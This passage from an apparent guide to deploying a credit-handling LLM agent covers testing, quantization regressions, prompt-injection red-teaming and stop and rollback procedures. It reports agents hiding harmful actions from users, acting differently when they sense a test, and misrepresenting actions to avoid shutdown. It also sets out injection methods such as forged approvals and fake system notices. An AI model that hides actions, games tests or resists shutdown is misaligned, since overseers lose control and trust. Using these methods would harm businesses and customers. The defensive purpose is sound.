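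A model that succeeds in 64% of benchmark retail runs may still reach 99.3% on the wholesaler's task, which is much narrower because the agent only has to find an order number and a count. If it falls short, the engineers can narrow the task further, so that the agent proposes a credit only when the email gives both numbers in figures. Every other claim would then go to a clerk and take six minutes, as it does today. The results should therefore list wrong credits, unnecessary handovers and missed handovers separately.

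Some errors are unacceptable however rare they are. The wholesaler won't release the agent if a draft in any test contains another customer's data. A small mistake in a reply about a late delivery matters much less, because a clerk reads the reply first. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but is unacceptable working on its own. If the agent passes these tests, it moves only to a supervised trial on live cases.

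### If the model can tell it is a test

Test results are useful only if the agent behaves the same way in live work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, and there is some evidence of this in open-weight models.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models to tell test conversations from real ones. Twenty-four did better than chance, though the best was still worse than people. Much of this ability came from recognising the format of typical test questions. The researchers also tested how adding a sentence to harmful requests affected compliance. Telling models that a grader would assess the answer reduced compliance by about 5 percentage points on average. Telling them the situation was real reduced it by about 6 points, while telling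 them it was hypothetical raised it by 30 points in one model. The wording clearly affected the models' behaviour, but not simply by making them behave better when they were told they were being watched.

In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models showed the same pattern. This doesn't prove that suspecting a test made the models act more safely, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests. In one episode, the model wrote that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated evaluation, but then carried out the dangerous instruction.

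A firm cannot be sure from reading the model's reasoning whether being tested changes its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, regardless of what the models wrote. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

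None of these studies measured errors in routine office work, and a model that miscounts broken cases probably does so whether or not it detects that it is being tested. The wholesaler should still take the easy precautions of keeping the word "test" out of all addresses, customer names and tool results, and making dates and order numbers look normal. Once the agent handles live email, the engineers compare its error rate there with the test result. A large gap means the test cases are unrepresentative or the model behaves differently in tests, and the firm should trust the live figure either way.

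### What to rerun after a change

A regression test reruns old cases to see whether a change has broken something that used to work. Any change to the release bundle calls for a regression test, but not always one that reruns every case.

| Change | What the wholesaler reruns |
|---|---|
| New or fine-tuned model | All 50 cases ten times, 430 new credit cases and the attack tests |
| Compression, inference server or chat template | All 50 cases ten times and 430 new credit cases, with a count of failed tool calls |
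| Prompt | All 50 cases ten times, plus 430 new credit cases if the change affects credits |
| A tool or its description | Every case that uses the tool and ten that should not, ten times each |
| A rule in the policy gate | The engineers' attacks on the gate, then every credit and stop case |

Compression is the easiest of these changes to underestimate. Quantization, a form of compression, stores each of the model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. Suppose the wholesaler's engineers want to go from eight bits to four so they can use a cheaper card. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of change on customer service agents, with 456 runs for each version of a model. On telecom tasks, Gemma-4-31B's final score fell only from 66.7% at 16 bits to 65.4% at four, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5%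 to 38.3%.

The score didn't show this because the benchmark allowed ten failed calls per run, which gave the agent time to recover. When the researchers counted only runs with at most two failed calls as successes, the gap grew to 16.7 points. The wholesaler's harness stops a case after 15 model runs, so its agent also has limited room for failed calls. Eight-bit versions showed almost no damage. Qwen3.6-27B was unharmed even at four bits, while the older Qwen3.5-27B made more of these errors, so a firm can't assume that models from one family respond the same way.

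Other results suggest looking beyond the final score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found little change in coding agents' accuracy after compression to four bits, but one model, Devstral, tried its tool in 21% to 27% of tasks instead of 42%. A study cited in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) found that four-bit compression reduced performance by 1% to 3% on tool use tests and by 10% to 15% on realistic applications. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared how well eight-bit and four-bit models recovered from failed tool calls. For a small Qwen model, the difference ranged from 50 points in favor of one version to 35 points in favor of the other, depending on the prompt. The firm therefore has to test the compressed model with its own prompt.

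Some differences between two test runs are noise. Jang and colleagues repeated one set of 456 runs without changing anything, and the average score moved by about 1.5 points. The wholesaler should compare results case by case. If the agent succeeds 99% of the time on every case, about five of the 50 cases will show one failure in ten runs by chance, but only about one full test in five will include a case with two or more failures. An engineer reads every failed run, and if a case that used to pass all ten runs fails twice, the wholesaler holds the release until someone finds the cause.

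This also avoids a problem that *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes, in which developers see an overall score move by a few points and don't know why. Whenever the live agent makes a new kind of mistake, the engineers add it to the set.

### Free tools

The wholesaler doesn't have to write all the test software itself.

- **Inspect**, from the UK's AI Security Institute, runs a set of cases through an agent as many times as the engineers choose, applies their grading code and shows each run in a log viewer. It can run the agent's tools in containers and works with models on the firm's own server.
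- **Harbor** runs many trials of an agent in containers and provides a standard format for tasks and graders.
- **Thinkingbox**, the software behind Li and colleagues' study, supplies a simulated customer, separate tool sessions for each run and checks on the final database. It expects tools that use the MCP standard, so the wholesaler would have to adapt its own.
- **Langfuse** and **Phoenix** record the steps of each run, and both can apply graders to them. Langfuse also manages sets of test cases, and a firm can host it on its own machines.

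For the wholesaler, Inspect and a short script that compares two copies of a database are probably enough. None of these tools includes the 50 cases or the clerks' decisions about the right answers, and preparing those will be most of the work.

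## Red-teaming the agent against prompt injection

An agent that handles ordinary emails correctly may still follow instructions in a malicious one. Red-teaming tests for this by deliberately attacking the agent. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent carry out the attacker's goal. The rate depends on the test as well as the model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's published rates for Claude Opus 4.6 alone ranged from 0% to 78.6% across different kinds of environments.

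### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

Much of the public evidence comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The results appeared in March 2026. In 41 scenarios, 464 participants planted text in material that an agent would read during an ordinary task, such as an email, a document or a code repository. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded more often against agents that call tools, as the wholesaler's does (4.8%), than against agents that write code (2.5%).

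An attempt counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also kept it from the user. One judge checked the tool call, and a language model graded the visible reply for any sign of the attack. The organisers required concealment because people tend to read only an agent's final message. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment criteria in about half of those. The 16% also matters to the wholesaler, since a bad credit costs the same whether or not the agent mentions it.

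*Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that whether an attack stays hidden depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task after obeying the planted instruction. At the wholesaler, the agent might request a false credit and then write the café a normal reply. A clerk who saw the reply but not the tool call would probably approve it.

More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on a set of hard science questions was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Kimi K2 both answered about 85% of those questions correctly, but the attack success rate was 8.5% for Gemini and 4.8% for Kimi.

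The open-weight models generally did worse than the Claude and GPT models. Participants successfully attacked DeepSeek V3.1 at least once in every scenario it was tested in. They also successfully attacked SecAlign 70B, a model trained specifically to resist planted instructions.

The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. They worked 53% of the time on the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), highlights this one-way transfer and describes "universal" attacks that work across many scenarios and models. One family of nearly identical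 texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

An attack developed against a strong commercial model will probably also work on a firm's small open-weight model. An attacker can also download the exact model the wholesaler uses and practise on it without being detected.

In some ways, the competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas an outsider would have to guess at the wholesaler's prompt and tools. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their filters and ran most models without written reasoning, although reasoning seems to have helped Kimi K2 resist a little. They tested each attempt only once, and many successful attacks failed when they reran them on the same model. All the leading developers have since replaced the models in the test.

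### Newer models, closed and open

Gray Swan built a benchmark from the competition's attacks and keeps adding to it. Schneier (2026) quotes results from July in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 in one try and a 2.0% chance within 15 tries. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a version of the test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Opus 5's rate within 15 tries was 4.8% on this version, compared with 2.0% before, although the set-up had also changed in other ways. Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0%. The test also covered other developers' models, including Qwen 3.8. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate among them, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

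Other comparisons also favour the leading closed models. CAISI found that DeepSeek models were easier to trick than leading US models into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. A newer paper, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested agents in simulated versions of more than 50 business systems, including Gmail, PayPal and Salesforce. With both models running in the same harness, OpenClaw, attacks planted in the agent's tools and data succeeded 41.7% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 17.7% against GPT-5.5, although the two models completed ordinary tasks about equally well.

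Open-weight models also differ from one another. F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, gives models a composite security score (higher is better). In July, GLM-5.2 scored 46.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.1. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) lists the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B at 81.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra at 83.7. A firm could use these scores to decide which models to test first, but they are weak evidence of how a model will behave with the firm's own tools.

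### Low rates that do not mean resistance

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average and that newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5, compared with 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. A weak model can get a low rate simply by performing its tasks badly, so this result alone is not a good reason to choose the smaller model.

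Chen and colleagues found a clear case of this in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. In office tasks involving email, calendars and documents, only 7.2% of planted attacks succeeded against it, compared with 63.1% against GPT-5.2 in the same harness. But GPT-OSS-120B finished the legitimate part of the task in only 43 of the 107 attack cases. When the malicious request came directly from the user, so the agent didn't have to find it, 61.7% of attacks succeeded. They conclude that the model often failed before a planted attack could take effect.

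The wholesaler could easily misread its own results in the same way. If the attachment reader crashes on the test PDFs, every attack in a PDF will fail, but those attacks may work once an engineer fixes the reader. The wholesaler therefore needs to record whether the planted text reached the model and whether the agent handled the honest complaint correctly.

Chen and colleagues judged whether an attack succeeded by the final state of the simulated systems, which also avoids missing attacks that worked. Agents built with two of the four harnesses often carried out a harmful action and then wrote a refusal, so a tester who read only the refusal would have thought the defence had worked.

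### New attacks and repeated attacks

Models often resist the attacks in a published test better than attacks written specifically for them. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments from January 2025 with AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that researchers also used to test Progent and CaMeL. The experiments targeted an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting such attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tested them on other office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated environments, so the attackers did not need to know the details of the system they would face.

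CAISI also measured how repeated attempts affect an attack's success rate. It tested five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files. The average success rate was 57% with one try at each task and 80% with 25 tries.

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

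At the lowest success rate in the March competition, 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Anyone can send the wholesaler 200 emails at almost no cost. *AgentCanary* (2026) likewise attributes the main threat of prompt injection to its persistence and scale, more than to the success of a single attempt.

Measured results show that the formula is only an approximation. The second row below comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last two rows come from Anthropic's system card, which reports a test with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

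| Model | Success in one try | Number of tries | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% |

The formula's prediction is too high here because the successes cluster. Attacks succeed almost every time in some scenarios and almost never in others, so the average rate doesn't apply to any of them. Resending the same text after it fails also adds less than trying a new idea. Real attackers can do better than these averages if they learn from each failure, or worse if the firm notices them. The measured rates over many tries are still far higher than the single-try rates, so the firm should judge its agent by how it performs over many tries.

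The wholesaler can also limit how many attempts an attacker can make. If the harness passes at most five emails a day from any one sender to the agent and sends the rest to a clerk, an attacker with one address needs 40 days to make 200 attempts. An attacker with many addresses can get around this limit, but the policy gate issues credits only on the sender's own orders, so a new address with no orders cannot get a credit.

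### What penetration testers found

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM ran penetration tests on two commercial products. In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. The researchers' hidden instructions escaped one product's monitoring, and they described the steps that led to this.

The first product read bug reports and proposed fixes, using open models on the company's own servers. When a bug report contradicted the code, the assistant often treated the report as correct. The researchers could therefore report an invented error and get the assistant to change its working copy of the code to match. The wholesaler faces the same problem when a customer's email contains a price or quantity that differs from the order. Its gate takes both from the database, but a draft reply could still repeat the customer's figures.

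The developers had limited the assistant to a list of apparently harmless commands. Two of those commands had little-known features that could start any other program, which gave the researchers control of the container. From there they could reach cloud storage that held copies of other code projects.

The assistant also posted detailed answers when an attack failed. An attacker could practise on a project of their own and use the answers to improve the attack before trying it on a more valuable target. The wholesaler's replies could help an attacker in the same way. If the gate refuses a credit, the reply should say only that a colleague will look into the claim, without naming the rule or the limit.

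The second product let customers build their own agents. When asked for code to connect the server to an outside machine, the model output a warning that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it. The container did not limit outgoing connections, and files persisted between sessions.

The first product's developers had treated starting the assistant as consent to everything it then did, although users could not see the hidden instructions. They had also relied on their command list and on cloud security designed for ordinary programs. Two products are a small sample, and the researchers had access to the first one's source code, which sped up their work. The wholesaler's agent has no command line and its containers can reach only listed addresses, so most of these routes are already closed, though an engineer still has to confirm this.

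### A one-week exercise

Two engineers can red-team the wholesaler's agent in a week on the isolated test copy, with invented customers and no live credentials.

On Monday, the engineers choose five harms from the action inventory: a credit on another customer's order, a credit for more cases than were broken, another customer's prices in a reply, a promise of a full refund, and a false note in the agent's memory. For each, they write a check on the log or the final state of the test systems. To test for leaks, they put a made-up code word in another customer's record and search the drafts for it.

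On Tuesday, the engineers plant the instructions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gray Swan, when testing a new model, planted text only in places that any malicious outsider could reasonably reach. At the wholesaler, those places are the subject line, the visible text of an email, text hidden by formatting, a quoted "earlier conversation" and an attached PDF. For each harm, the engineers write four kinds of instruction: a plain command, a false claim that someone has already approved the action, an imitation of a system notice, and a request worded as part of the complaint. The quoted conversation deserves particular care because, in one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a forged email thread made it look as though an employee had already agreed to a $2,500 payment.

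Tests should plant text in several places because position can change the result. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, found that when an agent met the planted text mattered more than the text's tone. Cleaning only the first tool result would have covered 67% of the successful attacks and missed the rest. Rashidi used older, small models, but all 460 trials together cost less than $0.36 in model fees, so a small firm can afford to repeat this kind of test.

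**Wednesday: run everything.** Five harms, five places and four wordings make 100 attacks. The engineers run each one ten times, because an attack that fails once may work on the next try:

5 × 5 × 4 × 10 = 1,000 runs.

At 12 seconds each, 1,000 runs take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If every run reached the harness's 45-second limit, they would take 12.5 hours, which still fits overnight.

During the day, the engineers try a published test kit. CAISI has released an improved version of AgentDojo that works with Inspect, the test software the wholesaler already uses. The new version adds tasks in which an attacker tries to steal a user's files, send phishing emails or run a program. Chen and colleagues' platform is also open source, though it is designed for tools that use the MCP standard. These kits use their own simulated tools, so they are better for comparing two models than for finding faults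 in the wholesaler's harness.

On Thursday, the engineers read the logs for attacks that nearly worked and rewrite them. A language model can do much of the rewriting. In customer-management tasks, Chen and colleagues' automated attacker succeeded about 37% of the time with its first version and more than 85% of the time within three rounds. The engineers hold back some test cases, as CAISI did, to check whether a rewritten attack works on emails it was not written for. A clerk should also spend an hour inventing attacks, because clerks know which excuses sound normal in this business.

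**Friday: record and repair.** For every attack, the engineers note whether the agent read the text, whether it tried to do what the text asked, and which limit outside the model stopped it. Suppose the overnight runs gave these results:

| Planted goal | Agent tried, out of 200 runs | Stopped automatically | Would have reached a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit on another customer's order | 24 | 24, by the policy gate | 0 |
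| Credit for too many cases | 46 | 15, by the policy gate | 31 |
| Another customer's prices in a reply | 9 | 9, by the order lookup | 0 |
| Promise of a full refund | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| False note in memory | 17 | 0 | 17 |

The agent obeyed injected instructions in 134 of 1,000 runs, but that total doesn't show which attacks the gate stopped. The gate stopped every credit on someone else's order, but it could not stop a $1,445 credit for 17 cases when the customer had reported 12, because the amount was under the $1,500 cap. No automatic check screened the agent's drafts for false promises to the customer. The engineers could add a rule that holds back any draft containing the word "refund" or an amount that differs from the approved credit. The rule would miss some wordings, so they also test the clerks on 20 of the bad drafts, as they do with planted wrong credits.

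Testers should count distinct attacks as well as successful runs. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large set of attacks may be one attack repeated. If all 38 false promises came from the same wording, the firm has found one weakness and still knows little about any others.

### Filters and hardened models

An input filter is a separate classifier that reads incoming text before the agent does and estimates whether it contains planted instructions. The wholesaler could run one on every email and attachment and send suspicious ones to a clerk. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest emails, clerks would get only two extra cases a day.

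Anthropic's system card describes a test in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then ran it on newer models. Anthropic's filters cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 0.39%. Repeated attempts offset much of that protection. With 200 tries at each scenario, the attacker still succeeded in 11 of the 40, compared with 27 without the filters.

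The wholesaler would have to find its own filter and would probably get a weaker one. If that filter catches 95% of attacks and the model follows 10% of the rest, each try has a 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% chance of success. At that rate, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent tries. The real figure could be higher, because the harmless-looking wording that gets an attack past the filter may also make the model more likely to follow it.

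Filters and models that do well against fixed attacks can still fail when attackers adapt. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested leading models against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a chatbot. Standard disguises, such as codes and role-play, worked at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the successful attacks used another model to rewrite the request after each refusal, and they usually worked within one or two rewrites. Jailbreaks differ from prompt injections, but filters have the same problem with both. A filter that blocks everything in a published kit may only detect the kit's wording.

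A hardened model has had extra training on attacks to teach it to ignore planted instructions. This training helps, and it probably accounts for much of the advantage of recent Claude models. It is still hard to say which model is safest. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark of existing attacks but worse in the coding test without filters, where the trained attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5. *Beam Model Technical Report* adds that this attacker was trained on Claude models, so comparisons with other developers' models need caution.

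Firms should be wary of hardening a model themselves. Zorz reports research in which training on more prompt injection attacks made agents easier to hijack. Because the wholesaler has only two engineers, it will get more from choosing a better model or changing the agent software that runs it. When Chen and colleagues moved GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's agent software to OpenClaw, the success rate of planted attacks fell from 46.7% to 35.6%.

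### After a clean result

Suppose the firm adds a filter, repeats the exercise and finds that none of 200 attempts to get a false credit succeeds. That result wouldn't justify raising the $1,500 cap or letting small credits through without a clerk. By the 3/*n* rule, it is compatible with a true success rate of 1.5%, and at that rate another 200 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one false credit. The rule also assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, but CAISI's new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81% without any change to the model.

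Prompt injection remains a concern even with strong models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark of business workflows, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but one working attack is enough to show that a model can fail.

The wholesaler should therefore set permissions by asking what would happen if the agent obeyed every planted instruction. Under the current limits, false credits could cost the firm at most $9,000 a day, and only if clerks approved them all. If the firm can't afford that loss, it needs a lower limit, however well the agent did in testing. But a bad test result is a good reason to take permissions away at once.

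The engineers repeat the full exercise whenever they change the model and at least every three months, adding newly published attacks each time. Any attack that has worked stays in the test set, even after they fix the fault that let it through.

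## Stopping the agent and undoing its actions

When the agent does harm despite the tests and limits, the firm has to stop it, restore a working version, and repair what it changed. Each task needs its own preparation, because stopping the agent or restoring an earlier prompt doesn't recover money or correct a customer's balance. If the firm corrects the balance without fixing the fault, the agent may issue the same credit again.

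### The stop switch

Telling an agent to stop may not stop it, because the message only adds text to the model's context. The model doesn't read the message until its next run, and the harness may carry out another tool call in the meantime. Once the model does read it, it may still give more weight to its task or to a planted email. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown.

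Revoking the agent's credentials works whatever the model writes, because the accounting system checks the login and refuses the request. If the firm cuts the network, the request never arrives. The wholesaler's stop switch is a short script on a machine that the agent cannot reach. It does four things:

1. It sets the policy gate to refuse every call and cancels all pending approvals. This takes about a second, but it depends on the gate working.
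2. It disables the agent's accounts for email, accounting and the order database, and closes their open connections. Disabling a login often leaves existing connections alive.
3. It blocks all traffic to and from the tool runner, because a token that the harness obtained a few minutes earlier may still be valid.
4. It holds any approved replies that have not gone out and any credits that customers cannot spend yet.

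The script leaves the machines running, because shutting them down could destroy evidence.

Sometimes it is enough to restrict the agent without stopping it completely. The joint guide recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and designs that keep part of a system working when another part fails. The wholesaler can switch off only the credit tool and let the agent keep drafting replies about late deliveries. If nobody knows what caused the problem yet, stopping the whole agent is safer.

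A stop switch doesn't help much against fast damage. The PocketOS database was gone in nine seconds, before anyone could have used one. A switch is more useful against slow damage, such as a fault that costs a few hundred dollars an hour, and it keeps a fast accident from happening again.

Any clerk at the wholesaler may switch off the agent without asking a manager. About 25 emails arrive in an hour. Answering them by hand takes 150 minutes, while checking the agent's work takes about 33. A needless one-hour stop therefore adds about two hours of clerk work, which costs $60, whereas the agent can give away up to $9,000 in a day. An engineer and the finance manager decide together whether to restart it, which takes longer.

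Every three months, an engineer presses the switch on the live agent during a quiet hour, without warning the clerks, and measures how long the agent takes to stop acting. The engineer then tries each disabled login and a token issued just before the stop to check whether any still work. The clerks work by hand for an hour. At least one rehearsal a year takes place while the engineer who wrote the script is on holiday. A firm that no longer has enough people to handle a full day's email by hand will hesitate to press the switch when it should.

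### Half-finished cases

Suppose someone presses the switch after the agent has credited the café but before the reply goes out. The café now has $1,020 on its account but no explanation of why. In a worse case, the tool runner has sent the credit request but not received an answer, so nobody knows whether the credit exists.

A script can search the log for every case that has the short record written before a credit but not the full record written after it. A clerk then checks those cases against the ledger and finishes them by hand.

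The harness should not resume interrupted tasks when the agent restarts, because the agent may pay a customer twice. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that can be restored after a crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob under a random reference number and then crashes. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of paying. It makes the transfer again with a new reference number, and the bank treats it as a new payment.

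Banks and payment services normally catch repeated requests by their reference numbers, but this works only if the second request is identical to the first. A language model writes the request from scratch each time, and even at the setting that minimises randomness, small rounding differences in the chips can change the text.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B and simulated services. All ten trials that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate transaction, and none of the ten without a restore did. They placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the trials show that a restore can cause duplicates but don't measure how often it does. They also found reports of repeated tool calls or similar problems for all 12 frameworks they surveyed, none of which guarantees that an action happens exactly once.

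According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), when an agent resumes from a chosen checkpoint, LangGraph reruns every model call and tool call that comes after it, while CrewAI skips tasks that the checkpoint records as complete. CrewAI could still repeat an action if a crash occurs after the action but before it is recorded.

At the wholesaler, the harness, not the model, builds the reference from the clerk's approval number. A second request under approval A-3907 therefore carries the same reference, and the accounting system rejects it. If the provider doesn't offer this check, the tool runner searches the ledger for the reference before booking anything.

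### Going back to an earlier release bundle

The wholesaler stores its last five release bundles, each with a list of its parts' hashes. Bundles that use the same 27-gigabyte model share one copy of it, so most take up very little space.

To roll back, an engineer uses the log to find the last bundle that worked properly and checks its hashes. The engineer loads it on the test copy, runs the 50 test cases and the case that went wrong, and only then installs it on the live system. The engineer restores the whole bundle together because an old prompt with a new tool description, for example, is a combination that nobody has tested.

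Rewinding an agent must never undo certain things, including security fixes, password cancellations and the list of used approvals. Zheng and colleagues show why with a dishonest employee who asks an agent to delete one customer's data. After a manager approves and the agent deletes the data, the employee rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and has it delete a different customer's data with the same approval. The second deletion succeeded when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals. The wholesaler's gate keeps that list outside the bundle.

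### Memory and the server's cache

An agent that saves notes can carry an attack from one case to the next. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which a web agent read one manipulated product page and saved the page's hidden instructions in its notes. It later recalled them on other websites and bypassed permission checks. Restoring the old prompt and model would not have removed the instructions, because they were in the notes.

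At the wholesaler, an approved note takes effect only with the next release bundle, so restoring an earlier bundle also removes the notes added since. If someone approved a false note in March and the firm discovers it in June, the note is in every bundle since March. Each note includes the identifier of the email that led to it, so an engineer can find all the notes from the same sender and remove them individually. The engineer also checks any note that summarises others, because it may repeat the false claim in different words.

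To save time, the inference server stores the results of calculations on text it has already processed in a KV cache. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026), Shah and Kathrotia found that this cache can still contain an abandoned line of work after the application has removed it from the transcript. Across seven families of open-weight models, the leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. They expect the problem mainly in servers that keep a session open over many turns. The wholesaler starts a new session for every email, so its risk is probably small, but restarting the server after a rollback takes a few minutes and removes that risk.

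### Agents that rewind themselves

Some researchers want agents to return to an earlier state without waiting for an engineer. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves the agent's context and working files each time the model makes a decision. If the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores the files and context from that checkpoint and adds the note, so the agent can try something else.

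The researchers tested the system on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements. With GPT-5.4, the agent completed 62.2% of the assignments when it carried on after a mistake and 87.8% when it could rewind. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, it completed 78.7% when it carried on, 83.1% when it could rewind, and 70.8% when it started over with notes from earlier attempts. Among 50 runs that were already stuck, carrying on rescued 8% and rewinding rescued 30%.

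The most useful result for anyone planning a rollback comes from switching off parts of the system.

| What the agent could restore | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it carried on | 62.2% |
| Files and context, with a note | 87.8% |
| Files and a note, but not the context | 65.9% |
| Files and context, without a note | 51.2% |
| Context and a note, but not the files | 43.9% |

An agent whose context was rolled back but whose files were not performed worse than one that was never rolled back. A firm could have the same problem if it restores its agent but not the records the agent works from, or restores the records but not the agent.

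AgentRewind would not help the wholesaler much. It restores only files in the agent's workspace and cannot undo a network request, such as one that issues a credit or sends an email. In the test, the agent also learned which requirement it had failed, but nobody tells the wholesaler's agent that a credit was wrong. AgentRewind would be more useful to a firm whose agent writes code in a sandbox. Zhuang and colleagues tested rewinding only with two closed models, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version.

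### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The action inventory already records whether the firm can undo each action. For repairs, it helps to sort actions into three kinds. A reversible action, such as saving a draft, leaves no trace that matters once someone undoes it. A compensable action has already affected somebody, but a new action can offset it. For example, the firm can charge back a credit that a customer has spent. An irreversible action, such as sending a customer a reply that contains another customer's prices, has no adequate remedy because a second email cannot undo the disclosure.

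The same action can move from one kind to another as time passes. The firm can cancel a credit before the customer is able to spend it, has to charge it back afterwards, and may never recover it once the money has gone to a closed account. Several techniques keep actions in the reversible stage for longer:

- **Snapshots** record the state of a database or disk at one moment. They are quick to make and restore, but a snapshot on the same disk or account can disappear along with the original.
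- **Soft deletion** marks a record as deleted and hides it. A separate program, with a login that the agent doesn't have, removes it for good after 30 days or so.
- **Delayed sending** holds each approved email for a while. With a 30-minute delay, the wholesaler can recall about 12 replies at any moment.
- **Staged writes** go into a waiting area first, and another program copies them to the live records after checking them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which holding outside actions for such a check reduced irreversible mistakes.

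Each technique adds a delay or some storage, and none costs much for a firm that answers complaints within hours.

For work that takes several steps, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method in *Sagas* (1987). They divided a long job into steps T₁, T₂, … Tₙ and gave each step a compensating action C₁, C₂ and so on. Either every step succeeds, or the job fails after some step *j* and the software works backwards:

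T₁, T₂, … Tⱼ, Cⱼ, … C₂, C₁.

After a clerk approves the café's claim, the wholesaler's software runs a short saga.

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| 1. Book the $1,020 credit | Book a charge of $1,020 |
| 2. Claim the money from the carrier | Withdraw the claim |
| 3. Send the reply | None, apart from a correction |

The promise to the café comes last because it can't be undone. If the carrier's system rejects the claim because the driver recorded 40 intact cases, the software reverses the credit and passes the claim to a clerk.

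A saga doesn't return the system to exactly its earlier state. The ledger shows both the credit and the charge that reversed it, and someone may have acted on the credit in between. This is another reason to make customers wait until the next day to spend it. The compensating action can also fail, so the software has to keep retrying it and alert a person if it keeps failing.

### 140 wrong credits

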